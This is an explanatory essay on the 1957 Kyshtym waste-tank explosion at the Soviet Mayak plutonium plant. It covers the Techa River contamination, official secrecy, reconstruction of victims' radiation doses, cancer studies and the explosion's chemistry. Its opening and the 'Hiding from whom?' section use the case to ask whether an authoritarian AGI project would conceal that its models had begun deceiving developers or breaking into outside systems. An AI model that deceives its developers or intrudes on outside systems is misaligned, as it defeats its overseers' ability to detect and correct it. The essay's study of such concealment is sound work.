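# The Kyshtym disaster of 1957, its concealment, and what it suggests about an authoritarian AGI project

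## What was Mayak, and why was it secret?

The Kyshtym disaster was an explosion in a tank of radioactive waste on 29 September 1957 at Mayak, the plant in the southern Urals where the Soviet Union made plutonium for its nuclear weapons. Soviet officials gave no public account of it until 1989. The case bears on whether an authoritarian project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would reveal or hide evidence that its models had begun to deceive their developers or break into outside systems. AGI means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and an authoritarian AGI project is one directed by a state without free elections, independent courts or a free press.

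Mayak, whose name means "beacon", lies about 15 kilometres east of the town of Kyshtym. In secret papers it was called Chelyabinsk-40, after its workers' town, and neither the plant nor that town appeared on public maps. The historian Kate Brown explains in *The Kyshtym Explosion* that the disaster was named after Kyshtym because it did appear on them.

### How a reactor makes plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs atoms that split when a neutron hits them and release more neutrons, which split more atoms. Only about 0.7 per cent of the atoms in natural uranium, those of the isotope uranium-235, are suitable. Separating them from the much more common uranium-238 is slow and expensive. Plutonium-239 avoids the need for this separation, because a reactor can make it from the uranium-238.

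Zhores Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* describes how Mayak's first reactor made plutonium. Operators loaded about 150 tonnes of natural uranium, in some 40,000 small cylinders with thin aluminium jackets, into tubes running through a stack of graphite. Each uranium-235 atom that split gave off two or three neutrons. The graphite slowed these neutrons, some of which then split more uranium-235. Uranium-238 atoms absorbed others and turned into neptunium-239, then plutonium-239. Water flowing through the tubes carried off the heat. After some months, or more than a year, the operators dropped the cylinders into a pool beneath the reactor, left them there for several weeks while the shortest-lived radioactive substances decayed, and sent them to a separation plant.

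There the staff dissolved the fuel in nitric acid and extracted the plutonium and uranium. Irradiation changed the fuel very little (the share of uranium-235 fell only from 0.71 to 0.69 per cent), so the plant had to dissolve tonnes of metal to get a small mass of plutonium, and could reuse the uranium.

The fragments of split atoms stay behind in the acid. They are unstable and give off energy as they decay, and in a concentrated solution that energy becomes heat. Nobody can stop the decay, and two of the main fragments, strontium-90 and caesium-137, take about 30 years to lose half their activity. Operators therefore have to keep cooling any tank that holds this liquid, which is called high-level waste. Mayak's staff stored such solutions for a year to cool before extracting more plutonium and uranium from them, according to *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran,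 Norris and Suokko, 1993).

### Measuring radioactivity and dose

Radioactivity is measured by how many atoms in a material break down each second. One becquerel is one breakdown per second, a tiny amount. The older unit, the curie, is 37 billion breakdowns per second and was originally the activity of one gram of radium. A million curies (1 MCi) is 37 million billion becquerels, or 37 petabecquerels (37 PBq). The 1957 explosion released about 20 MCi, as much as 20 tonnes of radium.

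Absorbed dose is the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of tissue, measured in grays. One gray is one joule per kilogram, which would warm water by less than a thousandth of a degree, but radiation does harm by breaking molecules inside cells. Some kinds of radiation do more damage than others for the same energy, so the sievert adjusts the dose for biological harm. For the beta and gamma radiation that mattered most around Mayak, one gray counts as one sievert. Older documents use the rad and the rem. One gray is 100 rads, and one sievert is 100 rems.

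Natural background radiation in many cities is 0.001 to 0.002 sievert a year. Around 1990 the annual limit for both Soviet and American nuclear workers was 0.05 sievert. A dose of about one sievert can cause radiation sickness, and estimates of the dose that kills half the people exposed to it range from 2.5 to 6.5 sieverts. Smaller doses raise the risk of cancer years later. Cochran and colleagues assume one cancer death for every 10 sieverts summed over a population, or one death if 1,000 people each receive 0.01 sievert, but they note that this factor is much debated.

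### The race for the bomb

The Soviet atomic project was small until the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In the middle of that month, Stalin summoned Boris Vannikov, the commissar of munitions, and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the research. *Making the Russian Bomb* (Cochran, Norris and Bukharin, 1995) quotes his order: "Provide us with atomic weapons in the shortest possible time!" On 20 August the leadership created a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, and nine days later it created the First Main Directorate, headed by Vannikov, to run the work day to day. Beria controlled the Gulag labour camps, which gave the project as many construction workers as it needed.

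Kurchatov chose to make a plutonium bomb first because uranium was so scarce. Building at Mayak began in November 1945. According to Medvedev, the first 10,000 prisoners arrived in July 1946, the camp held 20,376 by the end of 1947, and prisoners and soldiers together numbered 45,000 in 1948. Other sources give higher totals. Cochran and colleagues cite a report of 70,000 inmates from 12 camps, and The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* quotes documents released by the CIA that list about 60,000 convicts, plus 25,000 men who had fought for the Germans under General Vlasov. Medvedev's prisoner count comes from a handbook of the camp system and is probably the most reliable, though it includes only the prisoners held on one date. The soldiers were hardly freer than the convicts. Many had been prisoners of the Germans, and one of them, Anatoly Vyshimirsky, recalled that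 the state treated them as second-class people.

The first reactor started up in June 1948 and the separation plant that December. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, with a core of Mayak plutonium. There was only enough plutonium for one bomb. When Stalin asked before the test whether it could be used to make two weaker bombs instead, the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, said it could not.

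An accident seven months before the test shows what this meant for the people at the plant. By January 1949 the reactor's aluminium tubes had corroded so badly that water was wetting the graphite. The operators shut it down on 20 January, and Stalin was informed. According to Medvedev, the safe course was to drop the fuel cylinders into the pool and process them as usual. But the fall could damage their aluminium jackets too badly for reuse, nobody could be certain that the fuel already held enough plutonium for one bomb, and there was not enough fresh uranium for another load. The other course was to lift the cylinders out from above, sort them by hand and put the sound ones back. Beria, Vannikov, Vannikov's deputy Avraami Zavenyagin and Kurchatov chose this second course to save the uranium. In 39 days the plant's male staff and thousands of prisoners took out 39,000 cylinders. Kurchatov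 went into the reactor hall and sorted cylinders himself. Yefim Slavsky, then the reactor's chief engineer, wrote later that those who made the decision accepted that staff would inevitably be irradiated. Medvedev is sure that more people suffered than in the containment of Chernobyl, but neither he nor anyone else has a count.

The managers also had reason to fear for themselves. Cochran and colleagues, in their history of the bomb, repeat a story that Beria matched the honours he gave after the successful test to the punishments he would have given for a failure. In the story, the men he would have had shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour, those who would have received the longest prison terms got the Order of Lenin, and so on down. The story may be too neat to be true. Still, the physicist Lev Artsimovich was heard to say how bloody the test would have been if the bomb had not gone off.

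The pace of work exposed workers to high doses of radiation. Cochran and Norris's *A First Look at the Soviet Bomb Complex* puts the average dose at the first reactor in 1949 at 0.94 sievert, three times the industry's own limit and several hundred times the natural background. In 1951 the average was 1.13 sieverts. Doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in 2,089 workers while the plant was establishing production. That figure leaves out the prisoners and soldiers, for whom no statistics survive. Prisoners had no dosimeters, the badges that record exposure, so even before any concealment there were no measured doses to report. In 1951 two of the plant's doctors treated 13 prisoners who had been digging a trench beside the separation building, one of whom had received a fatal dose from the soil alone.

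Stalin died in March 1953. His successors arrested Beria in June, had him shot before the end of the year, and put the nuclear programme under a new Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a name that did not reveal its work. The ministry supervised production from uranium ore to finished warheads and had more independence from the Kremlin than Beria's managers had. Its leadership was unsettled in 1957. Zavenyagin, its second minister, died on the last day of 1956, two more men held the post in the next seven months, and in July it went to Slavsky, the engineer who had watched over the reactor in 1949. He had been in office for two months when the tank exploded, and he stayed until 1986.

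### The machinery of secrecy

*The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) lists national security and the wish to show Soviet society in the best light among the motives for Soviet secrecy. The military motive is clear at Mayak. When Stalin ordered a second set of atomic plants in 1949, in Siberia, he wanted them better hidden and better protected from nuclear attack than those already running. Keeping such a secret could also mean hiding other things. To warn the villagers downstream about the waste in the Techa River, for example, officials would have had to explain where it came from.

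The state kept Mayak secret mainly by means of the closed city, a town left off public maps that nobody could enter or leave without a permit. Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that the physical isolation of these towns and the evasive language used about them came from the Gulag. The numbers in their names were postal. According to the Nuclear Museum in the United States, the bomb laboratory 60 kilometres from the city of Arzamas was first called Arzamas-60, but was soon renamed Arzamas-16 because the authorities feared that the "60" would give away its location. Mayak's town, now called Ozersk, had between 80,000 and 100,000 inhabitants by the end of the Soviet period, and according to The Guardian's *The graveyard of the Earth* (2016) the state had erased them from the census. The town appeared on maps only in 1989.

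Life inside was good by Soviet standards. Brown describes how officials vetted employees for political reliability and health, had them sign oaths of secrecy, and in return gave them higher pay, better housing and medical care, and better schools for their children. People stayed silent partly out of fear, but they also had a lot to lose by talking, and many were proud of the work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, residents voted to keep their fences and guards, according to a Wilson Center summary of a talk by Brown.

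The builders got no such bargain. Prisoners who had served their sentences at an atomic site knew where it was, so until Stalin's death the authorities usually shipped them to the mines around Magadan, on the Pacific side of Siberia. Medvedev quotes archives that show 10,348 people from secret weapons sites held there under guard on 1 January 1952. Soldiers were sent too. A woman who had worked at Mayak and married a soldier there described travelling east with him and their three-month-old son in a goods wagon and then in the hold of a steamer. The authorities began to release these people in 1954 and 1955, but only after they had signed a pledge never to speak of their former work, on pain of arrest.

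Finally, each person received only the information his own task required. Only senior scientists and administrators knew that other atomic sites existed, and the rules forbade transfers between sites. Officials took care to keep people from different plants apart even in exile. Some of the scientists who built the first Soviet bomb did not learn until the 1990s that it copied an American design, which spies had supplied. Georgi Malenkov had sat on Beria's Special Committee in 1945, but according to Cochran and colleagues, when he took over the government in 1953 he knew nothing about the hydrogen bomb that his scientists were to test that August.

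### Hiding from whom?

This secrecy kept information from different groups of people. *Concealment from the public* means hiding something from everyone outside the project. The 1949 reactor breakdown is a clear example, because Stalin was told at the time but the reasons for it stayed secret until 1995.

In the 1970s a senior engineer at Tomsk-7, a plutonium plant in Siberia, discovered a vast quantity of radioactive discharge there and wrote about it to the Communist Party's Central Committee and to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Cochran and Norris, citing the newspaper *Izvestiya*, report that the engineer was reprimanded and threatened with expulsion from the party. Because the letter had been sent, concealment from superiors may have failed in this case, but the punishment would have discouraged other engineers from writing.

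*Concealment between units* means hiding something from colleagues elsewhere in the project, as when the atomic sites kept their staff from knowing that the other sites existed.

Who knows about an accident determines who can respond to it. If only the public does not know, the rulers can still repair the fault if they care to, though people living nearby cannot protect themselves. If the rulers do not know either, nobody with the power to stop the work has a reason to. Operators who never hear of an accident at another plant may also unknowingly repeat it. So we can conclude fairly little about AGI from the fact that authoritarian states lie to their citizens. A government could hide a model's dangerous behaviour from the whole world and still act on it, provided that the engineers who saw the behaviour had told someone in charge, and that other laboratories training similar models had heard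 about it too.

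## What did the waste in the Techa River do, and who was told?

The Techa is 240 kilometres long and about 22 metres wide in summer. It flows from Mayak across a plain and eventually drains into the Arctic Ocean. In 1950 about 23,500 people lived in 41 villages along its banks (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009, *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*). Mayak had begun emptying radioactive waste into the river in 1949, and nobody had told the villagers.

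Ostroumova, Preston and colleagues (2008), in *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, put the total released into the river at 76 million cubic metres of waste containing 2.75 million curies (about 100 PBq). That is more radioactivity than the 1957 explosion later spread beyond the plant. The releases lasted until 1956, but about 95 per cent of the radioactivity entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951, or about 4,000 curies a day.

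### Why the river?

Mayak kept its most concentrated waste in tanks, but it also produced large volumes of weaker liquid. Glen Reeves, a doctor at a US military radiobiology institute, writes in the foreword to *Analysis of Chronic Radiation Sickness Cases in the Population* (1994), by Kossenko, Akleyev and colleagues, that the plant discharged waste with less than one millicurie (37 million becquerels) per litre straight into the river. In the mid-1990s, when officials still forbade people to drink from the Techa, its water held about 10 becquerels of strontium-90 per litre.

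Reeves blames hurried work, carelessness, accidents and the influence of the biologist Trofim Lysenko. Stalin trusted Lysenko, who did not believe that radiation doses too small to cause immediate illness could do harm later. Reeves writes that the scientists of the time saw no threat to the people downstream.

Ignorance probably explains only part of it. A Soviet committee set exposure limits in 1946, and from 1948 the rules distinguished workers from the general population, so officials knew that the public needed some protection. They also had other places to put the waste. The plant built a new pond on the upper river in August 1951 and began sending waste to Lake Karachay, a small lake on its own land, late that year. More dams followed in the mid-1950s and early 1960s. Engineers could have built the ponds and dug wells for the villages before the separation plant started up in December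 1948, but that would have taken time. In 1949 the same managers irradiated their own staff rather than wait for fresh uranium, and they most likely postponed the ponds and wells to avoid delay too.

### From the river into bone

The villagers drank the river water, which they preferred to well water. They also cooked with it, bathed and fished in the river, and watered their gardens from it. More than half of the year's flow came in April and May, when the snow melted, and the floods left radioactive silt on the meadows. Standring and colleagues put the contaminated flood plain at 240 square kilometres. Cows grazed there and passed the contamination on in their milk. Anyone who spent time on the bank was also exposed to gamma rays from the mud, mainly from caesium-137.

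Strontium-90 did the most lasting damage inside the body. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so the body builds it into bone. Children are especially vulnerable because their bones are growing. Once in the bone, strontium-90 stays for years and gives off beta particles. These travel only a few millimetres through tissue, so much of their energy goes into the bone marrow, where blood cells form. Caesium behaves like potassium, spreading through the soft tissues and leaving the body within months.

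*Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) reports reconstructed doses for 48,036 people who had lived by the river or on the land contaminated in 1957. The typical dose was 0.21 gray to the marrow but 0.03 gray to the stomach, which stands in for soft tissue generally. About 84 per cent of the marrow dose came from radioactive substances inside the body.

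Nobody had given the villagers dosimeters, so researchers had to estimate their doses afterwards. Strontium-90 remains in teeth, and detectors outside the body can also measure it. Its beta particles cannot escape through the skin, but they emit X-rays that can as they slow down, as Giussani, Lopez and colleagues (2020) explain in *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation*. From such measurements, Shishkina and colleagues estimated how much strontium-90 an adult in one of two reference villages took in each year. They adjusted that figure for each person's village, age and, where available, individual measurement, then used the known mix of the waste to estimate the intake of other substances. For radiation from outside the body, they multiplied the dose rate on the riverbank by the time a person spent there and added smaller amounts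 for time spent elsewhere outdoors and in the house. They ran the calculation 1,500 times with different plausible inputs. An individual's true marrow dose could easily be three times higher or lower than the central estimate.

### Who learned what, and when

The villagers did not know what the plant upstream was or what it released, and the state kept both secret until 1989. The managers knew they were discharging waste, but they seem to have realized how far it had spread only in the summer of 1951, when survey teams measured radiation along the river.

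The authorities acted first in Metlino, the nearest village, seven kilometres from the point of release. In mid-August 1951 they banned the use of river water there and supplied clean water instead. The worst release came in October. Researchers in Chelyabinsk have since estimated that accidental discharges that month put about 1.23 MCi into the river, including more than 60 per cent of the strontium-90, caesium-137 and other long-lived substances that it received. People in the other villages were still drinking the river water, and they had no new wells until 1953 and 1954.

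Medical teams began examining villagers in 1951 and first diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in 1952. These specialists could record the diagnosis in their own files, but the state classified all such work, and the patients did not learn the true nature of their illness. Ostroumova and colleagues note that neither the residents nor their health workers knew the doses. This removed one source of bias from cancer statistics, because a doctor who does not know who received a high dose cannot report that person's cancer more diligently than someone else's. It also left local doctors with no way to connect a patient's illness with the river.

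Between 1953 and 1961 the authorities moved about 7,500 people out of some 20 villages, including Metlino in 1956, without telling them why. The resettlement after the 1957 explosion took about two years. In the villages that remained, officials fenced off the flood plain and banned fishing, keeping ducks and geese, and grazing animals or growing crops by the water. People who had heard nothing of radiation and thought well water was worse than river water had little reason to obey.

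These measures came too late to do much good. According to Shishkina and colleagues, the villagers took in about 95 per cent of their strontium-90 between 1950 and 1953. Standring and colleagues also judge that resettlement had a limited effect because people had already received most of their dose. Average doses in the resettled villages ranged from 0.035 to 1.7 sieverts. Muslyumovo, 78 kilometres downstream, was not resettled. In the summer of 2004, the strontium-90 in the river there was still six times the level at which Russian rules call for action.

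Diverting waste to Lake Karachay kept most of it out of the river, but it did not stay in the lake. In 1967 wind carried dried mud from the lake bed across the countryside, and by the 1990s a plume of contaminated groundwater covered about 10 square kilometres and was advancing 80 to 100 metres a year. Mayak continued discharging waste into the lake long after the secrecy ended. In 1994 alone it put in about 50 PBq, half as much as the Techa had received in total.

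The secrecy kept information from the public, but the rulers knew enough to order bans, wells, dams, resettlement and a secret medical programme, and the main releases into the river stopped within months of the survey. Information about the plant's own workers was less reliable. Reeves says that scientists admitted to him, off the record, that they sometimes left their dosimeters at home when they expected high exposure, and that some kept one accurate set of records for themselves and another for the safety staff. He also heard of "administrative" doses, where a worker went over the limit and somebody recorded a number at or just below it. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that even officials entitled to see the secret data saw exposure figures that were too low.

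### Chronic radiation syndrome

Two doctors who studied Mayak's workers, Angelina Guskova and G. D. Baysogolov, coined the term "chronic radiation sickness" for an illness that develops over months or years of exposure, rather than within days or weeks of one large dose. Later writers usually call it chronic radiation syndrome. Patients complained of headaches, weakness, bone pain, and poor sleep and memory, and they had too few white blood cells and platelets. They tended to recover once the exposure stopped.

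Between 1952 and 1961 doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in 940 of the roughly 28,000 people exposed along the river. Nearly two thirds of these patients were women. In Metlino the illness took a year or two to appear, but in adults further downstream it usually took four or five years.

A much smaller figure, 66 cases, most probably also refers to people exposed along the river, though writers sometimes attribute it to the 1957 explosion. The 940 patients were all riverside residents, and Kossenko and colleagues later reviewed their diagnoses and described the verified cases separately. The 66 are plausibly the cases confirmed by such a review, in which case they are already included in the 940 and the two figures should not be added together. Some people near the explosion did receive comparable doses. The 1,054 residents of the three closest villages averaged 0.57 sievert to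 the marrow, so illness there was possible, but this does not show that the 66 cases were among them.

The diagnosis is disputed for several reasons. None of the symptoms is specific to radiation, and exhaustion, headaches or a low white cell count can have many other causes in a poor village. The river also carried chemicals, including nitrates, chromium and manganese, that could have upset people's digestion. Doctors made the diagnosis without good estimates of individual doses. Decades later, researchers calculated that the average marrow dose at the time of diagnosis was about 0.44 gray, close to the threshold for even a mild form of the illness. There are also almost no cases elsewhere for comparison. Kossenko and colleagues point out that the disease is missing from the international classification, presumably because people elsewhere had not received such doses over such long periods.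 *Chronic radiation syndrome among residents of the Techa riverside villages* (2012) likewise describes it as seen mainly in Mayak's workers and in these villages.

There is also evidence that radiation was making people ill. The diagnosis was most common close to the plant, where gamma radiation was strongest, and blood counts fell during the years of highest exposure. In one set of examinations, about 35 per cent of exposed people had a reduced sense of vibration, compared with none of the unexposed people. The syndrome was probably real but diagnosed too often. This was hard to settle because secrecy prevented outside doctors from examining the patients while they were ill.

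### Counting the cancers

Cancer is easier to study, because researchers can compare death rates across thousands of people. To do this, they follow a cohort, a listed group of people, for decades. *Stochastic Effects of Environmental Radiation Exposure* (Krestinina, 2024) describes how the list grew. The original Techa River Cohort, drawn up between 1967 and 1970, held 26,437 people born before 1950 who had lived in the villages between 1950 and 1952. So the state was tracking the villagers' deaths about 20 years before it admitted what it had done to them. In 1997 researchers added people who had arrived between 1953 and 1960, and they later merged the list with one for the 1957 explosion, for a combined cohort of 47,950. The newest list, of about 63,000, also includes people born in the contaminated areas up to the end of 1960.

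Researchers trace the members through address bureaus, death certificates and cancer notifications. They then estimate the excess relative risk, the proportional rise in the cancer rate for each unit of dose:

cancer rate = background rate × (1 + excess relative risk × dose)

An excess relative risk of 0.06 per 100 milligrays (0.1 gray) means that a person who received 100 milligrays has a 6 per cent higher cancer rate than an otherwise similar person who received none. The background rate comes from the cohort itself, with allowance for age, sex and other differences. The share of cancers due to radiation, for a group with a given average dose, is then roughly

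excess relative risk × dose ÷ (1 + excess relative risk × dose)

Preston's *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts* (2024) gives the latest joint result, which covers the combined cohort. Mikryukova's *Lung cancer mortality risk in the South Urals Population* (2025) uses the larger list. The table includes these results alongside earlier ones. "Solid" cancers are all cancers except those of the blood and lymph, and the leukaemia figures exclude chronic lymphocytic leukaemia.

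| Outcome | Years | Cases | Excess relative risk per 100 mGy (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid cancer deaths, river | 1950–2007 | 2,303 | 0.061 (0.004 to 0.127) | Krestinina |
| Solid cancer deaths, river and Trace | 1950–2016 | 3,783 | 0.060 (0.018 to 0.107) | Preston |
| Leukaemia deaths, river and Trace | 1950–2016 | 86 | 0.22 (0.088 to 0.45) | Krestinina |
| Breast cancer cases, river | 1956–2004 | 109 | 0.50 (0.08 to 1.28) | Ostroumova and colleagues |
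| Lung cancer deaths, largest cohort | 1950–2020 | 925 | 0.094 (0.001 to 0.219) | Mikryukova |

The average dose in the combined cohort was 37 milligrays, so radiation raised the rate of solid cancer deaths by about 2 per cent. That is roughly 80 of the 3,783 deaths, with the interval running from about 25 to 145. *Solid cancer mortality in the Techa River Cohort (1950–2007)* attributed a similar share to radiation, about 50 of 2,303 deaths.

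Leukaemia is much rarer than solid cancer, but the contamination caused a far larger share of it because strontium-90 irradiates the marrow. In 2008 Akleyev, Krestinina and colleagues attributed 31 of 49 leukaemia deaths to the contamination. Krestinina's newer estimate of the risk is about a third of the one used then. With an average marrow dose of 278 milligrays, it implies that the contamination caused about 33 of the 86 leukaemia deaths.

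Radiation from the river and the explosion has caused something like 110 cancer deaths in the combined cohort. This estimate is rough because it multiplies an uncertain risk by an average dose. It also leaves out other diseases and misses deaths among the third of the cohort who moved away or whom researchers lost track of. Still, only very large errors would bring the true number into the thousands. Most cohort members who died of cancer would have died of it anyway, and neither they nor their doctors could tell which cases came from the river.

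Some of the results for particular cancers are uncertain. The interval for breast cancer runs from a small effect to a very large one. Ostroumova and colleagues attribute 12 per cent of the cases to radiation, but the share could be anywhere from 2 to 26 per cent. Mikryukova found that radiation could account for 3.5 per cent of lung cancer deaths, but the lower end of the interval is close to zero. *Radiogenic Risk of Lung Cancer Development in the Southern Urals Populations* (Silkin and Krestinina, 2025) found no significant increase in new cases of lung cancer. *Incidence and Mortality of Solid Cancers in People Exposed In Utero* (Akleyev, Deltour and colleagues, 2016) found no clear effect of the dose before birth among 16,821 people whose mothers had lived by the river or worked at Mayak.

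The cohort matters beyond the Urals because most of what we know about radiation and cancer comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who received their dose in an instant. International guidance assumes that the same dose does about half as much harm when it is spread over years, as it was on the Techa. Akleyev (2021), in *Radioepidemiological studies in the Urals*, concludes that the guidance understates the risk of slow exposure by a factor of two. *Radiation dose rate effects* gives this some support, with an excess relative risk of death from solid cancer of 0.6 per gray on the Techa and 0.5 among comparable bomb survivors. But the interval for the Techa runs from 0.04 to 1.3, so the data are also compatible with a risk half as large. For Mayak workers the figure is 0.16, against 0.46 among comparable bomb survivors, which suggests that slow exposure is less harmful. The Techa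 results therefore weaken the assumption that slow exposure is safer, without proving that it is equally harmful.

### The end of the joint studies

Much of this knowledge came from a US-Russian collaboration that has since ended. The US Department of Energy began paying for studies of Mayak's workers and neighbours in 1994, and a group of American and Russian scientists reviewed the work. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reports that the department ended its support after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The reviewers recommended finishing the analysis in the five projects still under way and publishing the results. Scientists from both countries presented their findings at a workshop in Vienna in May 2024, but many of the results had still not been published by December 2025.

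Foreign scientists have lost their funded role in the research, and the joint committee through which they could check it, at a bad time. Preston estimates that the number of people in the largest cohort who are still alive and within reach of the researchers will fall from 12,336 in 2017 to about 5,100 in 2030, and that about 950 of them will die of solid cancers in that period. Data on those deaths would narrow the wide intervals in the table. Russian researchers can still collect and analyse the data, and a Russian federal programme paid for Mikryukova's study, which in July 2025 reported a cancer risk from Mayak's waste.

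## Why did the waste tank explode in September 1957?

At 4.20 p.m. on Sunday 29 September 1957, tank 14 at Mayak blew up. It was one of the steel tanks that held the site's most concentrated waste, about two kilometres from the separation plant. The explosion was chemical, though some Western analysts later suspected an atomic bomb or a runaway chain reaction. The tank had lost its cooling, its water had boiled away, and the salts left behind had reacted with each other. Published accounts broadly agree on this much, but they disagree about when the cooling failed, whether anybody knew, and how powerful the explosion was.

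### The tanks

The storage site, which opened in 1953, had an underground steel-lined concrete vault with walls 1.5 metres thick and room for 20 tanks at a depth of 8.2 metres, though later counts put the number of tanks at 14 or 16. Each stainless steel tank had a volume of about 300 cubic metres and a concrete lid weighing about 160 tonnes. Water flowing between the tank and the vault wall carried off the heat of radioactive decay. Instruments measured the temperature and the level of the liquid.

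The usual figure of 70 to 80 tonnes for the contents of a full tank probably describes a tank that had already lost most of its water, because 300 cubic metres of liquid would weigh over 300 tonnes. *Секретный завод «Маяк». Первая атомная катастрофа* (Korniushko, 2023), a set of slides that relies on the Russian Wikipedia, gives about 256 cubic metres of liquid at first and 70 to 80 tonnes of dried waste by the time of the explosion.

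Once the vault held waste, radiation kept repair crews out. Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, write that the design of the heat exchangers made them impossible to repair. According to an account that Soviet nuclear officials published in 1990, some instruments also failed, and nobody could get close enough to fix them. The officials also wrote that as water evaporated from a tank, the tank grew lighter, floated upwards in its bath of cooling water and broke the seals on its pipes. Waste leaked into the cooling water, which the staff then had to clean in the same part of the plant that processed the waste. It could not handle the extra load, so the operators began cooling the tanks only some of the time.

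### Why the waste could explode

The ingredients came from the separation process. Mayak's chemists dissolved the fuel in nitric acid and added acetate, a salt of the acid in vinegar, which made the uranium come out of the solution as a nearly insoluble solid. Plutonium came out with it or stayed in the liquid, depending on its chemical form, which the chemists could change. They first made the two metals solidify together, leaving the fragments of split atoms in the liquid. Later they repeated the step with the plutonium in its soluble form to separate it from the uranium.

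The leftover liquid contained about 100 grams of sodium nitrate and 60 to 80 grams of sodium acetate per litre. Sodium nitrate gives off oxygen when it is hot enough, and sodium acetate burns. Gunpowder works in much the same way, with potassium nitrate supplying the oxygen and charcoal as the main fuel. While the salts stay dissolved, the water keeps them close to its boiling point, which is far too cool for them to react. *The causes and consequences of the nuclear disaster* (Ondrejcsik and Vass, 2025) and some other later summaries name the salt as ammonium nitrate. A Western reconstruction from 1980 included ammonium nitrate, but the Soviet process left sodium nitrate.

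Kabakchi's team heated samples of the dry salts, each about 100 milligrams, and recorded the changes in weight and heat to see when they react. Each acetate needs four oxygen atoms to burn completely and each nitrate supplies one, so the ideal ratio is four nitrates per acetate. A sample with a ratio of 3.74 began to react violently at 385 °C and released 620 kilojoules per kilogram. A sample with a ratio of 14.6 reacted slowly from 370 °C and released only 83 kilojoules per kilogram, because the surplus nitrate absorbed heat as it broke down.

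### How much heat the waste produced

The published mix of radioactive substances allows a rough estimate of the tank's heat output. About two thirds of the activity came from cerium-144 and its decay product, and a quarter from zirconium-95 and its decay product. Each decay in this mix releases an average of about 0.7 million electronvolts, or 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules, according to standard nuclear data. The tank held about 20 MCi, or 7.4 × 10¹⁷ decays per second, which gives about 80 kilowatts, as much as 40 electric kettles. The output would have been higher a year earlier if the same waste was already in the tank, since cerium-144 loses half its activity in about 285 days.

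At 80 kilowatts the waste could boil off at most three tonnes of water a day, so 256 cubic metres would have taken about three months to dry out, or longer if heat escaped through the walls. Once no water was left to carry heat away as steam, 80 kilowatts would warm 30 tonnes of dry salt from 100 to 350 °C in one or two days if none of the heat escaped.

### When did the cooling fail?

Kabakchi and colleagues trace the explosion to 1956, when staff shut off the tank's heat exchanger because of a fault. Specialists at the plant wrongly calculated that the waste would remain stable without cooling, and for more than a year nobody tried to cool the tank by other means. Water evaporated, nitrates and acetates collected at the surface of the waste, and a spark from a faulty measuring instrument set them off.

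Ondrejcsik and Vass describe a shorter failure, in which the temperature control of tank 14 broke down in September 1957, too little cooling water reached the tank, the waste dried out, and the salts heated themselves to between 330 and 350 °C and exploded without a spark. Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, writes that the cooling failed and nobody noticed. Naseer (2023), in *The 1957 Kyshtym disaster*, writes that the staff left a cooling failure unrepaired.

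The heat estimate suggests that the failure began before September, because a tank holding 256 cubic metres could not have boiled dry in four weeks. A tank holding just 70 to 80 tonnes could have, but it must already have lost most of its water. If cooling stopped completely in 1956, however, the tank should have dried out sooner than it did. Perhaps it kept losing heat to the surrounding water and concrete, or perhaps the staff topped it up. Most likely, the tank had poor cooling or none from 1956, dried slowly, and lost its last protection in September 1957.

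What set the salts off is less certain. The reported temperature of 330 to 350 °C is below the 370 to 385 °C at which the small samples reacted, so a spark could have been the trigger. But the tank could have exploded at a lower temperature than the samples even without a spark, because tens of tonnes of salt trap heat that a sample of a tenth of a gram loses almost at once. In a mass that size, even a slow reaction can warm the salts until they react faster and then explode.

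It matters more whether the staff failed to notice that the cooling had stopped or knew and did nothing. If nobody noticed, the plant lacked working instruments. If the specialists did make their calculation, people at Mayak knew the tank had no cooling and decided it was safe. The calculation is unlikely to be an invention, because it is so specific and so embarrassing to the plant. However, Kabakchi and colleagues' source for the error is a 1989 American newspaper report of what Soviet officials had said.

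### How big was the explosion?

Kabakchi's team also used their measurements to estimate its energy. Let x be the number of nitrate molecules for each molecule of acetate. When x is 4 or more, a kilogram of the dry mixture releases about 822.6 − 50.6x kilojoules. A kilogram of TNT releases 4,520. Dividing the first figure by the second, and multiplying by m, the mass of dry salt in tonnes, gives the equivalent in tonnes of TNT:

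W = 0.011 × m × (16.25 − x)

The English translation prints the last step as a division, but dividing would make the explosion equivalent to less than 50 kilograms of TNT. Only multiplication gives the paper's results.

For 30 tonnes of salt with x = 4, the formula gives 0.011 × 30 × 12.25 ≈ 4 tonnes of TNT. With x = 8.68, which is nine parts nitrate to one part acetate by weight, it gives 2.5 tonnes. At x = 16.25 it gives zero, because there is too little fuel. An explosion of 4 tonnes would have raised the pressure in the tank to about 90 atmospheres. One fiftieth of that pressure, acting on ten square metres, would lift a 160-tonne lid, so the lid's 25-metre flight does not prove that the explosion was much larger.

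Other estimates are higher. The same paper's formula for the height of the cloud from a partly buried explosion, 0.85 × W^0.2 kilometres, gives a rough check on them.

| Estimate, tonnes of TNT | Where it comes from | Cloud height by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4–4.1 | Kabakchi and colleagues, from 30 tonnes of salt | 1.0–1.1 km |
| 5–10 | An earlier estimate quoted by Kabakchi and colleagues | 1.2–1.3 km |
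| 25–29 | The ministry's commission in 1957, according to Korniushko | 1.6–1.7 km |
| 70–100 | Naseer | 2.0–2.1 km |

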